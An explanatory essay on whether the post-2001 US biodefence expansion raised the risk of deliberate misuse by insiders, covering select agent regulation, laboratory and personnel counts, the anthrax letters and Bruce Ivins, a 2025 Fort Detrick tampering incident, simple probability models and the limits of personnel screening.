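# Does security-funded research on dangerous capabilities increase the risk of misuse?

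## What was expanded after 2001, and what the dispute is about

Biodefence is government-funded work to protect people, livestock and crops from diseases spread on purpose. It covers vaccines, treatments, diagnostic tests and detectors, and the research behind them, much of which needs live samples of dangerous pathogens. After the anthrax letters of autumn 2001, the United States expanded this work very quickly, and more laboratories and institutions began to handle these pathogens. This raised the worry that a programme meant to prevent attacks might make one more likely, because a laboratory that studies a possible weapon is also a place where someone could obtain it. A similar worry now arises where governments and companies give outsiders access to powerful AI models for defensive work.

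People who say that biodefence spending "increases the risk" may mean any of three things:

- The expansion created more opportunities for misuse, meaning deliberate harm by a person. More people have access, more sites hold dangerous material and more people have the training. This is mostly a matter of counting.
- The expansion made misuse more probable. This follows from the extra opportunities only if the chance of misuse per person or per site did not fall enough to make up for them. New locks, inspections and background checks could have lowered it.
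- The expansion raised expected harm, which is the probability of each possible attack multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over all of them. A good vaccine reduces the damage from attacks that have nothing to do with the funded laboratories. Expected harm can therefore fall even while the chance of an attack by an insider (a person with authorised access) goes up.

Someone can accept that opportunities for misuse multiplied and still think the country benefited overall. Each programme should be compared with what would exist without it, and the difference in risk is the programme's marginal risk.

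Most of the publicly available numbers on the expansion come from two 2009 reports. *High-Containment Laboratories* is an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* is by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's policy analysts. Both reports distinguish biosafety, the prevention of accidental infection or release, from biosecurity, the prevention of theft and deliberate misuse. But when they discuss the overall risk from more laboratories, they often treat accidents and misuse together, although evidence about one is weak evidence about the other.

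### What US law controls

Congress created the legal category of "select agent" in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996, which it passed after the Oklahoma City bombing. The act directed the health secretary to list pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public health, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. It did not regulate possession, so a laboratory that kept a collection but neither sent nor received samples did not have to register. As a result, the government had no complete register of who held which agents when the anthrax letters arrived.

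Two further laws closed most of that gap. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made it a crime for "restricted persons", including people with criminal records and some foreign nationals, to transport or receive select agents. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 extended regulation from transfer to possession and use, and gave the Department of Agriculture (USDA) matching powers over agents that threaten animals and plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) oversees agents that threaten human health. An institution that wants to hold a select agent must now register, accept inspections, follow a written security plan and report any theft, loss or release immediately. Everyone with access needs federal approval, which depends on an FBI records check called a security risk assessment. Full registration became compulsory only in November 2003, so the official headcounts begin in 2004.

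Biosafety levels are a separate scale, from 1 to 4, that describes the precautions for a particular piece of work. Level 3 is for agents that can spread through the air and cause serious or lethal disease. It requires controlled entry, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows into the room and does not recirculate. Level 4 is for exotic agents with a high risk of life-threatening disease, such as the Ebola and Marburg viruses. Staff handle them in sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply, work inside a separate building or isolated zone, and shower before leaving. A "high-containment laboratory" is one at level 3 or 4.

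The select agent list and the biosafety levels only partly overlap. The Congressional Research Service found that, of the 73 human and animal select agents and toxins in 2009, 13 needed level 4 for any procedure, while 30 could be studied at level 2 in some circumstances. For the bacterium that causes anthrax, one of those 30, the guidelines recommend level 2 for routine diagnostic work and level 3 for more hazardous work. Many level-3 laboratories hold no select agents. West Nile virus, for example, calls for level-3 practices but was not on the list, so a laboratory that worked only with that virus did not need to register.

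For this reason nobody knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. GAO surveyed 12 federal agencies, and none knew the total or was responsible for determining it. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the main federal funder of this research, identified 277 level-3 laboratories in a survey that few institutions answered. The health and homeland security departments estimated 630 at levels 3 and 4 together, and outside experts criticised that figure too. The counts below cover only registered laboratories, so they are minimum figures.

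### Money, laboratories and people

Federal funding for civilian biodefence rose nearly eightfold, from $690 million in fiscal year 2001 to $5.4 billion in fiscal year 2008, according to Crystal Franco's article in *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*. The Congressional Research Service notes that analysts who defined biodefence differently found increases of similar size. Much of the money paid for things other than work with pathogens. Funding for biodefence research at the National Institutes of Health is more relevant here, and it grew even faster. GAO reports that it rose roughly thirtyfold, from $53 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2005.

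NIAID paid for two national level-4 laboratories and 13 regional level-3 laboratories, all at universities. The Defense Department began a $683 million expansion of the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. States used public health preparedness grants to build level-3 laboratories that could test suspicious samples. In 1998, only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a level-3 laboratory in their public health system; by March 2009, all 50 states did. Universities also built high-containment laboratories on their own initiative, because these helped them win grants and recruit staff.

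The number of level-3 laboratories registered with CDC more than tripled, from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, according to GAO. The count is inexact because an institution may call either one room or a whole suite a laboratory. The register was also barely a year old in 2004, and the largest one-year rise, to 782, came in 2005. Some of that rise may reflect late registration rather than new building, but the data are not enough to tell how much. The number of laboratories on USDA's separate register hardly changed, from 290 in 2004 to 281 in 2008. The combined total somewhat more than doubled, from 705 to 1,643.

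Institutions also came to have more CDC-registered level-3 laboratories each. The average rose from just under three to between five and six, while the number of institutions with such laboratories rose from 150 to 242. Universities added the most, going from 120 laboratories to 474.

The number of people with access grew far less than the number of laboratories. CDC had approved 8,335 people at the end of 2004 and 10,365 at the end of 2008, an increase of 24 per cent, and the 2008 figure was slightly below that of 2007. These totals include maintenance, security and IT staff, and people who worked only at level 2. The tripling of laboratories therefore does not show that three times as many people could do harm. The number of people is more relevant to the risk from insiders than the number of laboratories, which better indicates how many places hold material that someone could steal.

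The dispute is about what happened after 2001, but no comparable headcount exists from before 2004, so the years that matter most are missing. New funding was widening access during those years, but the law was also narrowing it. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 200 institutions destroyed their select agents or transferred them elsewhere rather than register under the new rules. The net change in the number of people with access between 2001 and 2004 is therefore unknown.

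### Two counts that seem to conflict

In February 2009 the Congressional Research Service counted about 15,300 people with active approvals, about 50% more than the 10,365 in the CDC series. The main reason for the difference is that the larger figure covers approvals through both CDC and USDA. GAO reports a further 4,149 people approved through USDA, for a total of 14,514.

That still leaves a gap of nearly 800 with no published explanation. Double counting in the 2009 figures is a possible but unconfirmed cause, since one person can have approval at several institutions. At the end of 2024, for example, 8,902 people held 9,225 approvals.

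Counts of level-4 laboratories are also easy to misread. The often-quoted figure of 15, from GAO testimony in October 2007, includes planned laboratories. Only five institutions had a registered level-4 laboratory that year. By June 2009, GAO counted seven laboratories in operation and another seven in planning, construction or commissioning. One of the unfinished laboratories was to replace an existing Army laboratory, so the expected total was 13. In 2000 the country had five, and for most of the previous half-century only two institutions had any.

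### Whether access is still growing

The official counts of approved people and registered institutions have both fallen by roughly two-fifths since early 2009. The Federal Select Agent Program (2025), which CDC and USDA run jointly, had 8,902 approved people and 230 registered institutions at the end of 2024, according to its latest annual report, published in September 2025. In early 2009, the combined figures for both regulators were about 15,300 people and 386 institutions. The 2024 totals also cover both regulators, so comparing them with the CDC-only figure of 10,365 people would make the decline in people look much smaller than it was.

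In the table, the figures for 2004 and 2008 come from GAO, the count of all registered institutions in early 2009 comes from the Congressional Research Service, and the 2024 figures come from the Federal Select Agent Program. The range for people in early 2009 runs between the two competing totals. A dash means these sources give no comparable number.

| Measure | 2004 | 2008 or early 2009 | End of 2024 |
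|---|---|---|---|
| Level-3 laboratories registered with CDC | 415 | 1,362 | – |
| Level-3 laboratories registered with USDA | 290 | 281 | – |
| Institutions with registered level-3 laboratories (CDC and USDA) | 191 | 279 | 181 |
| Institutions with registered level-4 laboratories | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| People approved through CDC | 8,335 | 10,365 | – |
| People approved through CDC or USDA | – | 14,514 to about 15,300 | 8,902 |
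| All registered institutions (CDC and USDA) | – | 386 | 230 |

The number of registered institutions has gradually fallen since 2015, apart from small rises in 2022 (one institution) and 2024 (four), but the number at Level 4 has risen from five to eight. About half of registered institutions (119) hold "Tier 1" agents, which regulators think pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. That share has stayed near half since 2015.

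The fall is easy to overinterpret. The register depends on which agents are listed, and regulators revise the list. A new version took effect on 16 January 2025, after the period these figures cover, so later counts may change even if laboratories do the same work. High-containment laboratories without select agents are not counted. The headcount also includes only people who currently have access. People who leave the register keep what they have learned, and each newly approved person adds to the number who have ever worked with these organisms.

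Some laboratories would still have access to select agents if the funding stopped. Those that test patients, animals and plants come across the agents during ordinary diagnosis, and in 2024 they sent the Federal Select Agent Program 1,484 reports of such finds. Some of these laboratories were not registered and had to register, destroy the sample or transfer it to an institution that could lawfully keep it. Any added risk from the funded research has to be measured against a baseline that includes this access.

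### The quarrel of 2008

Criticism of the boom was already public in 2007. Edward Hammond, director of the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, testified to a House subcommittee that October. The Congressional Research Service cites him for an estimate that existing and planned level-4 laboratory space had grown twelvefold since 2004. The argument became much sharper in August 2008, when the FBI alleged that a scientist at the Army's own biodefence institute had carried out the anthrax attacks alone. If the FBI was right, the attacks had come from inside the biodefence system, and the government had responded by expanding that system. Critics said the boom had made the country less safe.

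In December 2008, a national commission on weapons of mass destruction and terrorism recommended tighter government oversight of high-containment laboratories. The critics go further and argue that the programme should never have grown.

Scientists who defended the expansion mainly pointed to its purpose. NIAID said it needed the laboratories to develop vaccines, treatments and tests against biological attack, and the same work would help against natural outbreaks. Researchers also complained about the existing rules, which some in universities found too onerous to be worth the trouble. As remedies, some experts wanted compulsory biosafety training or broader security measures, while others thought better training and stronger self-policing by scientists would do more good.

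Critics pointed to the growing number of openings for someone with bad intentions, while defenders pointed to the benefits, so the two camps were largely answering different questions. The Congressional Research Service called the new capacity "a two-edged sword" and said explicitly that the added risk is hard to measure. Most of the experts who spoke to GAO said that every high-containment laboratory carries some baseline risk, so the total rises as laboratories multiply. But no agency was responsible for determining whether it rises in proportion to their number, or faster, or more slowly. The experts' claim also covers accidents, so it does little to settle the narrower question of misuse. Settling that would require some idea of how often a person with approved access misuses it, and in 2008 neither side had a figure.

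## How the number of people with access changes the risk from insiders

Estimating the risk from the number of people with access requires knowing the rate at which such people use their access to do harm. Nobody has measured this rate well. Simple arithmetic can still separate the effect of growth in the number of people from the parts of the estimate that depend on a guess.

### A simple model

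Suppose that N people have access to dangerous material, that each has the same small chance p of misusing it in a given year, and that nobody's behaviour affects anyone else's. The chance that a given person doesn't misuse it that year is 1 − p, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The expected number of misuses a year is N × p.

This example assumes one event per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person having access for one year. The rate is a round number chosen for illustration, and there is no evidence for choosing it over other rates. At the end of 2004, CDC had approved 8,335 people, which gives 0.083 expected events a year, or one every 12 years. By the end of 2008 it had approved 10,365, which gives 0.104 a year, or about one every ten years. The chance of at least one event in a decade is about 57 per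 cent with the 2004 number of people and 65 per cent with the 2008 number.

Under these assumptions, growth in headcount raised the expected number of insider events by 24 per cent whatever the value of p, because p cancels out when one year's figure is divided by the other's. A tiny risk would still be tiny after that increase, so the percentage alone is not enough to judge how worried to be.

The increase is also easy to offset, since a 20 per cent fall in p over the same four years would leave the expected number of events unchanged. The background checks and security plans that became compulsory after 2001 were meant to lower p, and a fall of that size would have been a modest success.

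### The anthrax letters and Bruce Ivins

The best-known event for estimating p is the anthrax attack of 2001. In September and October, someone posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five of them died. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail-sorting centre stayed closed until March 2005, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). In a 2009 report on select agent research, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cited an estimate of more than $1 billion for the attack's direct economic cost.

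The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of that strain, so the spores very probably came from a laboratory's stock. Investigators had to find out which laboratory and who had taken them.

In August 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army institute who had worked there with almost unrestricted access to the Ames strain. Meanwhile the FBI was developing genetic tests. It collected more than a thousand samples of the strain from laboratories and checked them for four genetic variants found in the spores from the anthrax letters. Eight samples had all four variants, and the FBI traced all eight to one flask at the Army institute. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where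 the flask was stored, and the investigators ruled him out.

Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist who had helped develop an anthrax vaccine, had created the spore batch in that flask and looked after it. The FBI's case against him combined the flask with circumstantial evidence:

- He had worked late at night in his laboratory just before both sets of letters went out, and could not explain why to the investigators' satisfaction.
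- The FBI judged that he had the skills and equipment to prepare the spores.
- In the months before the attacks, he had told a co-worker that he was having paranoid thoughts and feared he might not be able to control his behaviour.
- A few days before the attacks, he had sent a friend an email with wording similar to that of the letters.
- The FBI believed that he had later submitted a false sample from his laboratory to mislead the investigation.

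The investigators also interviewed the other people who had access to the flask's storage area at the relevant times. They checked alibis, laboratory notebooks and computers, gave some of these people polygraph tests, and assessed whether each had the necessary skills. They concluded that Ivins had acted alone.

In late 2001 the institute assigned Ivins to analyse spores from the letters, and he advised the FBI on technical questions. According to GAO, he also tested shared offices for contamination and cleaned a colleague's desk without recording it or telling his superiors. The institute barred him from its high-containment laboratories in November 2007, the same month it certified him as reliable. He died of an overdose on 29 July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

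The scientific part of the case is weaker than the Justice Department made it sound. At the FBI's request, the National Academies reviewed the laboratory work and published their findings in February 2011. The genetic results were consistent with the letter spores having come from the flask, but the reviewers found that science alone could not establish the spores' origin. The same variants could in principle have arisen separately in another culture. The reviewers also could not turn the eight matches into a reliable probability, because laboratories had passed Ames cultures to one another and the samples were therefore not independent. They also thought the evidence about the supposedly false sample was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed.

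The review did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI and the Justice Department replied that they had never relied on science alone. That is a fair point, but it means the case depends more on the circumstantial evidence, which has its own problems. Ivins passed a polygraph test about the attacks, and the FBI had already spent years on a suspect whom it later cleared. Even a perfect genetic match would identify only a flask. To connect the flask to Ivins, investigators had to correctly rule out everyone else who had access to it.

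These doubts matter less for assessing insider risk than they would in a trial. If someone else with access to the flask sent the letters, that person was also an insider. If the spores came from another laboratory's Ames stock, the culprit was most likely an insider there, although the spores could have been stolen or supplied unwittingly. The evidence that the attack began with someone's access to a laboratory is much stronger than the evidence that Ivins carried it out.

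The case cannot show that the post-2001 expansion created a dangerous insider, because Ivins was there long before it. He worked at the Army institute for 28 years, and a receipt record published by Rockwood (2011) in *The Anthrax Files* shows that he had custody of the flask from October 1997. His access came from the smaller defence programme that existed before the expansion. If the FBI was right about him, the case is evidence that an attacker can come from a defence laboratory, which is a reason to count insider risk as a drawback of such a programme at any size, but it does not show whether enlarging the programme raised that risk.

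Ivins's alleged motive also complicates the model. The FBI pointed out that the anthrax vaccine programme, his life's work, was in trouble in 2001 and that only an unexpected event seemed likely to save it. Discover's *Army Researcher's Alleged Anthrax Attack Raises Concerns Over Biodefense Labs* (2008) quoted an unnamed former senior official at the Army institute, who had told the *Los Angeles Times* that Ivins wanted more attention and money for biological defence. If that was his motive, the chance that a person misuses access depends partly on what they stand to gain or lose from the programme, which funding decisions can change. But GAO cautions that nobody can establish his motive conclusively, because he died before it was determined.

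### How little one event reveals about the rate

Assuming Ivins was guilty, GAO counted him as "one rogue insider" in about 60 years. Several thousand scientists and technicians had the opportunity to commit a similar crime during that time, and GAO concluded that the historical probability of a repeat was very small.

That conclusion depends on the number of person-years of access, and "several thousand" could be the number of people with access at any one time or the total over the whole period. In the first case, about 5,000 people over 60 years amount to 300,000 person-years, and the rate is about 0.33 per 100,000 person-years. In the second, 5,000 people with perhaps ten years of access each amount to only 50,000 person-years, and the rate is 2 per 100,000. The illustrative rate of 1 per 100,000 lies between the two. Both figures of 5,000 are guesses, because the government kept no headcount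 for most of those years.

Chance adds much more uncertainty than the denominator does. Rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so the number that occur can differ a good deal from the number expected. After seeing exactly one event, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the top is about 200 times the bottom. If the expected number were 0.025, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing any event at all, and if it were 5.6, there would be the same chance of seeing one or none.

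The table applies that range to the CDC headcounts, using the larger denominator of 300,000 person-years.

| Rate per 100,000 person-years | Chance of at least one event in ten years, with 8,335 people (2004) | The same, with 10,365 people (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 (bottom of the interval) | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.33 (one event in 300,000 person-years) | 24% | 29% |
| 1 (illustrative) | 57% | 65% |
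| 1.9 (top of the interval) | 79% | 85% |

The answer varies far more down a column than across a row. Someone who thinks the risk was negligible in 2008 and someone who thinks another attack was likely within ten years can both cite the same single event, and the growth in headcount changes neither view much.

The true rate may also be lower than one event suggests. People began to calculate insider risk because an attack had happened, and a rate estimated just after a disaster tends to be too high. The true rate could instead be higher, since the record contains only misuse that somebody noticed. In 2009 GAO found that no federal agency was responsible for actively looking for insider threats in these laboratories.

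Waiting for more data will not show whether the expansion increased the rate of attacks. Detecting a 24 per cent increase with ordinary statistical confidence would require several hundred attacks before the expansion and several hundred after it. Any conclusion about the effect of headcount therefore has to come from reasoning about who the people with access are and what they can do.

### Other insiders

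GAO's count of one leaves out attacks with less dangerous organisms. In 1996, 12 laboratory workers at a Texas medical centre fell ill after eating pastries that someone had deliberately contaminated with bacteria. Kolavic and colleagues, who described the outbreak in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1997, found that the strain matched one in the laboratory's collection. A court later convicted a colleague of the victims. The bacterium was not a select agent and everyone survived, so the case is weak evidence about the risk of mass casualties, but it shows how much an estimated rate depends on which events are counted.

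A more recent case comes from Fort Detrick, where on 29 April 2025 the government halted research at the Integrated Research Facility, a level-4 laboratory that NIAID runs separately from the Army's institute. Two days later Fox News reported, citing an unnamed health department official, that one researcher had poked holes in another's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel. The official said the person responsible had been fired and that the facility's director, who was on administrative leave, had been slow to report the incident.

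Stronger evidence came later from Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), who wrote on X that a contractor had damaged a protective suit on purpose because of a private quarrel with a colleague. OncoDaily's *Jay Bhattacharya Halts NIH Lab Operations Over Biocontainment Breach* reproduces the post, in which he also says that the incident took place in early March but that he did not learn of it until weeks later. According to the Baltimore Fishbowl, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a Senate committee that the FBI was investigating and that the contractor may have been exposed to Ebola. An NIH spokesman referred only to "personnel issues involving contract staff".

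The claim that tampering preceded the shutdown therefore rests on a public statement by the head of the agency that runs the laboratory, which is much stronger evidence than an anonymous tip. No independent finding has appeared. In March 2026, three members of Congress from Maryland wrote to Kennedy and Bhattacharya to ask what the FBI had found (Office of Senator Van Hollen, 2026). Their letter dated the incident to 10 March 2025 and assumed that the shutdown had since ended. It is also unclear whether this was the only incident. Fox News mentioned an earlier one in November without describing it, and The DisInformation Chronicle, an opinionated newsletter that relied on an unnamed NIH official, wrote of "several dangerous incidents".

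If Bhattacharya's account is right, a person with authorised access to a level-4 laboratory deliberately endangered a colleague. That is misuse, even though nobody stole a pathogen or attacked the public. Unlike the Ivins case, this one is directly linked to the expansion, because in 2009 GAO listed the same facility among the level-4 laboratories still in planning, construction or commissioning. A quarrel between colleagues can turn vicious in any workplace, but here the damaged equipment was supposed to protect someone from diseases such as Ebola.

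Not every alleged offence by a laboratory scientist should count as misuse. On 2 June 2026 the authorities arrested two scientists from NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories, according to KFF Health News' *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*. The charges were conspiring to smuggle mpox virus into the country and lying to border agents. FBI tests confirmed that the virus had been inactivated. Even if a court convicts them, counting the case as misuse would inflate the rate, because breaking import rules with an inactivated virus is different from trying to hurt someone.

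### The years since 2008

The model's 24 per cent increase covers a period that ended long ago. The number of people with access has since fallen by about two-fifths and, if p is unchanged, so has the expected number of insider events. At the illustrative rate, the ten-year chance of at least one event fell from 77 or 78 per cent in early 2009 (depending on which of the two competing totals is right) to 59 per cent at the end of 2024. A critic who relies on headcount alone should therefore accept that the risk from current insiders is now well below its 2009 level.

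These years also provide some evidence about p. If the headcount fell steadily, people with access accumulated about 190,000 person-years between early 2009 and the end of 2024. No mass attack by an approved insider using a select agent is publicly known from that period. At the illustrative rate of one attack per 100,000 person-years, 1.9 attacks would be expected, and the chance of seeing none would be about 15 per cent. The absence of an attack is therefore mild evidence against that rate and stronger evidence against higher ones. At rates above about 1.6 per 100,000, the chance of seeing none is below 5 per cent.

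Adding these years to the earlier 300,000 person-years lowers the top of the interval from 1.9 to 1.1 events per 100,000. The bottom falls in proportion, so the estimate is still uncertain by a factor of about 200. The calculation also depends on the people, rules and laboratories of the 2010s being comparable to those of the 1960s, which is doubtful.

### Whether the additional people were like the others

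The model assumes that everyone with access has the same probability, p, of misusing it, which gives a 24 per cent rise in expected events between 2004 and 2008. The rise would be 49 per cent if the 2,030 people added to the CDC register in that period were each twice as likely to misuse access as the original group, and 12 per cent if they were half as likely.

Researchers new to the field could pose more or less insider risk than established ones. The National Academies noted in 2009 that NIAID's regional research centres involved nearly 500 lead scientists, most of them new to biodefence. New people may have weaker ties to their colleagues, and their supervisors have had less time to notice anything unusual. GAO found that little was known about the new workforce, because laboratories did not have to report staff qualifications and there were no national training standards. That is mainly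 a concern about accidents, however, since inexperience makes a spill more likely but a competent attack less likely.

Long service doesn't guarantee trustworthiness either. Ivins had decades of experience, and the Army had given him its highest award for civilian staff. If experience brings both skill and chances to accumulate grievances, long-serving staff could be more dangerous than newer staff.

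Growth also varied by type of institution. According to GAO's figures, which cover CDC approvals, the number of approved people rose by 35 per cent at universities, from 2,309 to 3,110, by about 32 per cent at commercial and non-profit private laboratories, and by only 14 per cent at federal laboratories. The relevant increase was well below 24 per cent if insider risk is concentrated in government defence laboratories, where the FBI placed the anthrax attacker, and above 24 per cent if the risk is higher at universities.

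Net growth in the number of people with access also does not include turnover. When one approved person leaves and another takes the job, the headcount stays the same, but one more person has had access. Over a decade, a laboratory with high turnover gives many more people an opportunity for misuse than its headcount in any one year suggests.

### Whether access gives someone the ability to do harm

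Many people in the official count, such as maintenance and IT staff, could not carry out an attack with a pathogen on their own. Even scientists who know how to grow an organism may not know how to make a weapon from it. The National Academies argued that obtaining a pure culture is only the first step towards causing mass casualties, and often the least sophisticated, because the later steps require specialised equipment and further skills.

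This reduces the number of people who matter for the worst outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the 10,365 people approved in 2008 had the skills for a serious attack. The model should then use 1,000 as N for that type of event, and growth in the number of cleaners and computer technicians would hardly affect it. The risk would depend on how many people had joined the skilled group, but no published headcount lists that group separately.

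However, the National Academies added that a culture alone can be more than enough for someone who wants to cause fear instead of mass casualties. A person without the skills can also help someone who has them, and the threat scenarios in the Academies' 2009 report include a laboratory worker who acts as an accomplice, knowingly or not. Cutting a hole in a colleague's suit takes no scientific training. Counting everyone with access is therefore a reasonable way to measure the risk of sabotage and of attacks meant to cause fear, but a poor one for mass-casualty attacks.

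### Whether people act independently, and Sagan's argument

The expected number of people who misuse their access is N × p even if they influence one another, but the model's figure for the chance of at least one event is correct only if they act independently. If misuse tends to cluster, for instance because several people conspire or a badly run laboratory causes resentment, the same expected number of offenders is spread over fewer incidents. A decade without misuse is then more likely than in the model, but the incidents that do occur may involve more people and be harder to stop.

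A more serious problem arises if adding people changes how the others behave. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan made this argument about guards at nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (*Risk Analysis*, 2004). Engineers often add backups to make a system safer, assuming that the backups will fail independently. Sagan described three ways adding security staff can reduce security. Each new guard is another potential insider, and a single traitor may be able to defeat the protection the others provide. Guards may also become less watchful because each expects someone else to notice a problem. And managers who feel safer may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

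To illustrate the first effect with invented numbers, suppose a site faces a 1 per cent chance a year of an attack from outside, and each guard independently has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. Each guard also has a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of becoming the attacker. The combined risk is about 0.51 per cent a year with one guard and falls to a minimum of about 0.076 per cent with six. Each guard after the sixth adds more insider risk than he removes from outside, and with ten guards the total is back up to about 0.10 per cent.

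On those numbers, the first few guards are well worth adding, but Sagan argued that the benefits of adding more people run out and can reverse. A planner who counts only outside attackers will miss this. Biological laboratories can limit the problem by restricting what each person can reach. A guard who controls the entrance but cannot open the freezers adds much less insider risk than one who holds every key.

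The argument applies to scientists as well as guards. Additional colleagues might notice and report worrying behaviour, which would lower everyone's p as N grows. But they might also assume that a supervisor already knows. In the Fort Detrick case, people at the facility apparently knew about the damaged suit weeks before the head of NIH did, so witnesses alone were not enough to bring a quick response.

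## Whether screening can find a dangerous insider

The government tries to reduce the risk of misuse by checking people before they get access and monitoring them afterwards. Everyone who handles select agents goes through a basic check. Military laboratories and those with the most dangerous agents have added more checks.

### The security risk assessment

The basic check is the security risk assessment. Applicants give their fingerprints and answer questions about criminal history, drug use, mental health and military discharge. The FBI then searches federal databases for criminal records, links to terrorism and immigration problems. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed the system after the FBI accused Ivins. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) lists the people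 whom the law bars:

- anyone under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and fugitives from justice;
- unlawful users of controlled drugs;
- anyone whom the authorities have committed to a mental institution or formally declared "a mental defective", the law's own phrase;
- people who are in the country illegally, and citizens of states that sponsor terrorism unless they are permanent US residents;
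- anyone with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

Officials must refuse people in these groups. eCFR's *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, the government's online text of the current rule, also lets them refuse anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power, and anyone whose exclusion is necessary to protect public health and safety. Approval now lasts at most three years, down from five in 2009. Between renewals, the FBI receives an automatic notice if an approved person is arrested and fingerprinted. By 2009 it had also begun checking approved people's names against its databases about every six months.

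This screening searches existing records, so it cannot find a crime that nobody detected. Voluntary treatment for depression or bipolar disorder does not disqualify anyone.

Refusals are rare. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009), the National Academies report cited earlier, gives 192 refusals in 31,349 applications, or 0.6 per cent. Of the 58 people who appealed, 22 succeeded. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program denied access to 18 people. It does not give the number of applications that year, but approvals last at most three years, so keeping 8,902 people registered takes about 3,000 approvals a year. The refusal rate in 2024 was therefore probably no higher than 0.6 per cent.

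NSABB took the low refusal rate as a sign that institutions screen out unsuitable people before they apply, or that the prospect of a check deters them. The National Research Council replied, in effect, that a check that lets dangerous people through would also produce few refusals. Nobody knows how many dangerous people apply, so the rate cannot show which reading is right. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General inspected the FBI's programme and found effective management controls, but a well-run records check can still miss dangerous people who have no record.

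### Stricter checks for soldiers and for Tier 1 agents

The armed forces go further and run a biological personnel reliability programme. Such programmes began in nuclear and chemical weapons work, and they continually check the health, conduct and trustworthiness of people with access. A Defense Department directive of February 2004 required people who handle select agents to be emotionally and mentally stable, trustworthy and properly trained. It also required credit checks, a new background investigation every five years and continuing evaluation in between. An instruction in April 2006 set out the programme's criteria. Across government, personnel reliability programmes can also include psychological tests, random drug tests, polygraphs and a review of a person's complete medical records.

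The Army certified Ivins as reliable in 2007. After the FBI named him, a military review concluded that the services' policies had met or exceeded all federal and Defense Department requirements, according to GAO. That finding is about compliance, so it offers little reassurance if the requirements themselves cannot identify a dangerous person.

Civilian laboratories had no equivalent obligation until October 2012, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) created the Tier 1 category. HHS's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) requires institutions that hold Tier 1 agents to assess people before giving them access and monitor them afterwards. Institutions without these agents, roughly half of the total, need only the basic check.

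The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* describes a two-stage assessment. Before granting access, the institution looks at a person's credentials and background. Afterwards, it relies on observation, on people reporting their own problems and on colleagues reporting behaviour that worries them. The program also encourages laboratories to let people give up access temporarily, for example during a long illness, without having to tell the regulators.

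Regulators let each institution write its own procedure for assessing staff. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, inspectors check at a minimum that a formal description of the procedure exists and that the staff involved have enrolled and had training. An assessment is compulsory, so Culp (2013) overstated the case by arguing in *Lessons not learned*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that this freedom meant the new rules demanded no additional screening. But Culp also notes that the regulators' guidance proposed no role for mental health professionals. Assessments may range from thorough to a formality depending on the laboratory, and the national figures do not distinguish between them.

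### The base-rate problem

Any test for a very rare kind of person will mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90 per cent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. In a group of 10,000, it flags about 100 innocent people and has a 90 per cent chance of flagging the dangerous one. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous is:

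(0.9 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

One in 10,000 is a reasonable figure here. It corresponds to the illustrative rate of one attack per 100,000 person-years if each person keeps access for ten years.

Even if the test caught every dangerous person, only 1 per cent of those it flagged would be dangerous, barely more than before. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the test wrongly flagged one innocent person in 1,000 instead of one in 100, about 8 per cent of those flagged would be dangerous. For half of those flagged to be dangerous, the test could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 11,000.

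Real tests are much worse than the invented one. The National Research Council used an example from an earlier study of polygraphs, with a hypothetical 10 spies among 10,000 government employees. Examiners can make the test strict or lenient, and the table compares both settings with the invented test.

| Test, in a group of 10,000 | Dangerous people caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of those flagged who are dangerous |
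|---|---|---|---|
| Invented test, 1 dangerous person | 0.9 on average | 100 | 0.9% |
| Strict polygraph, 10 spies | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient polygraph, 10 spies | 2 | about 40 | about 5% |

The lenient polygraph classifies more than 99.5 per cent of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to a test's usefulness. This example also has ten times as many dangerous people as the first one. With only one spy, about 0.05 per cent of the people who failed the strict test would be spies.

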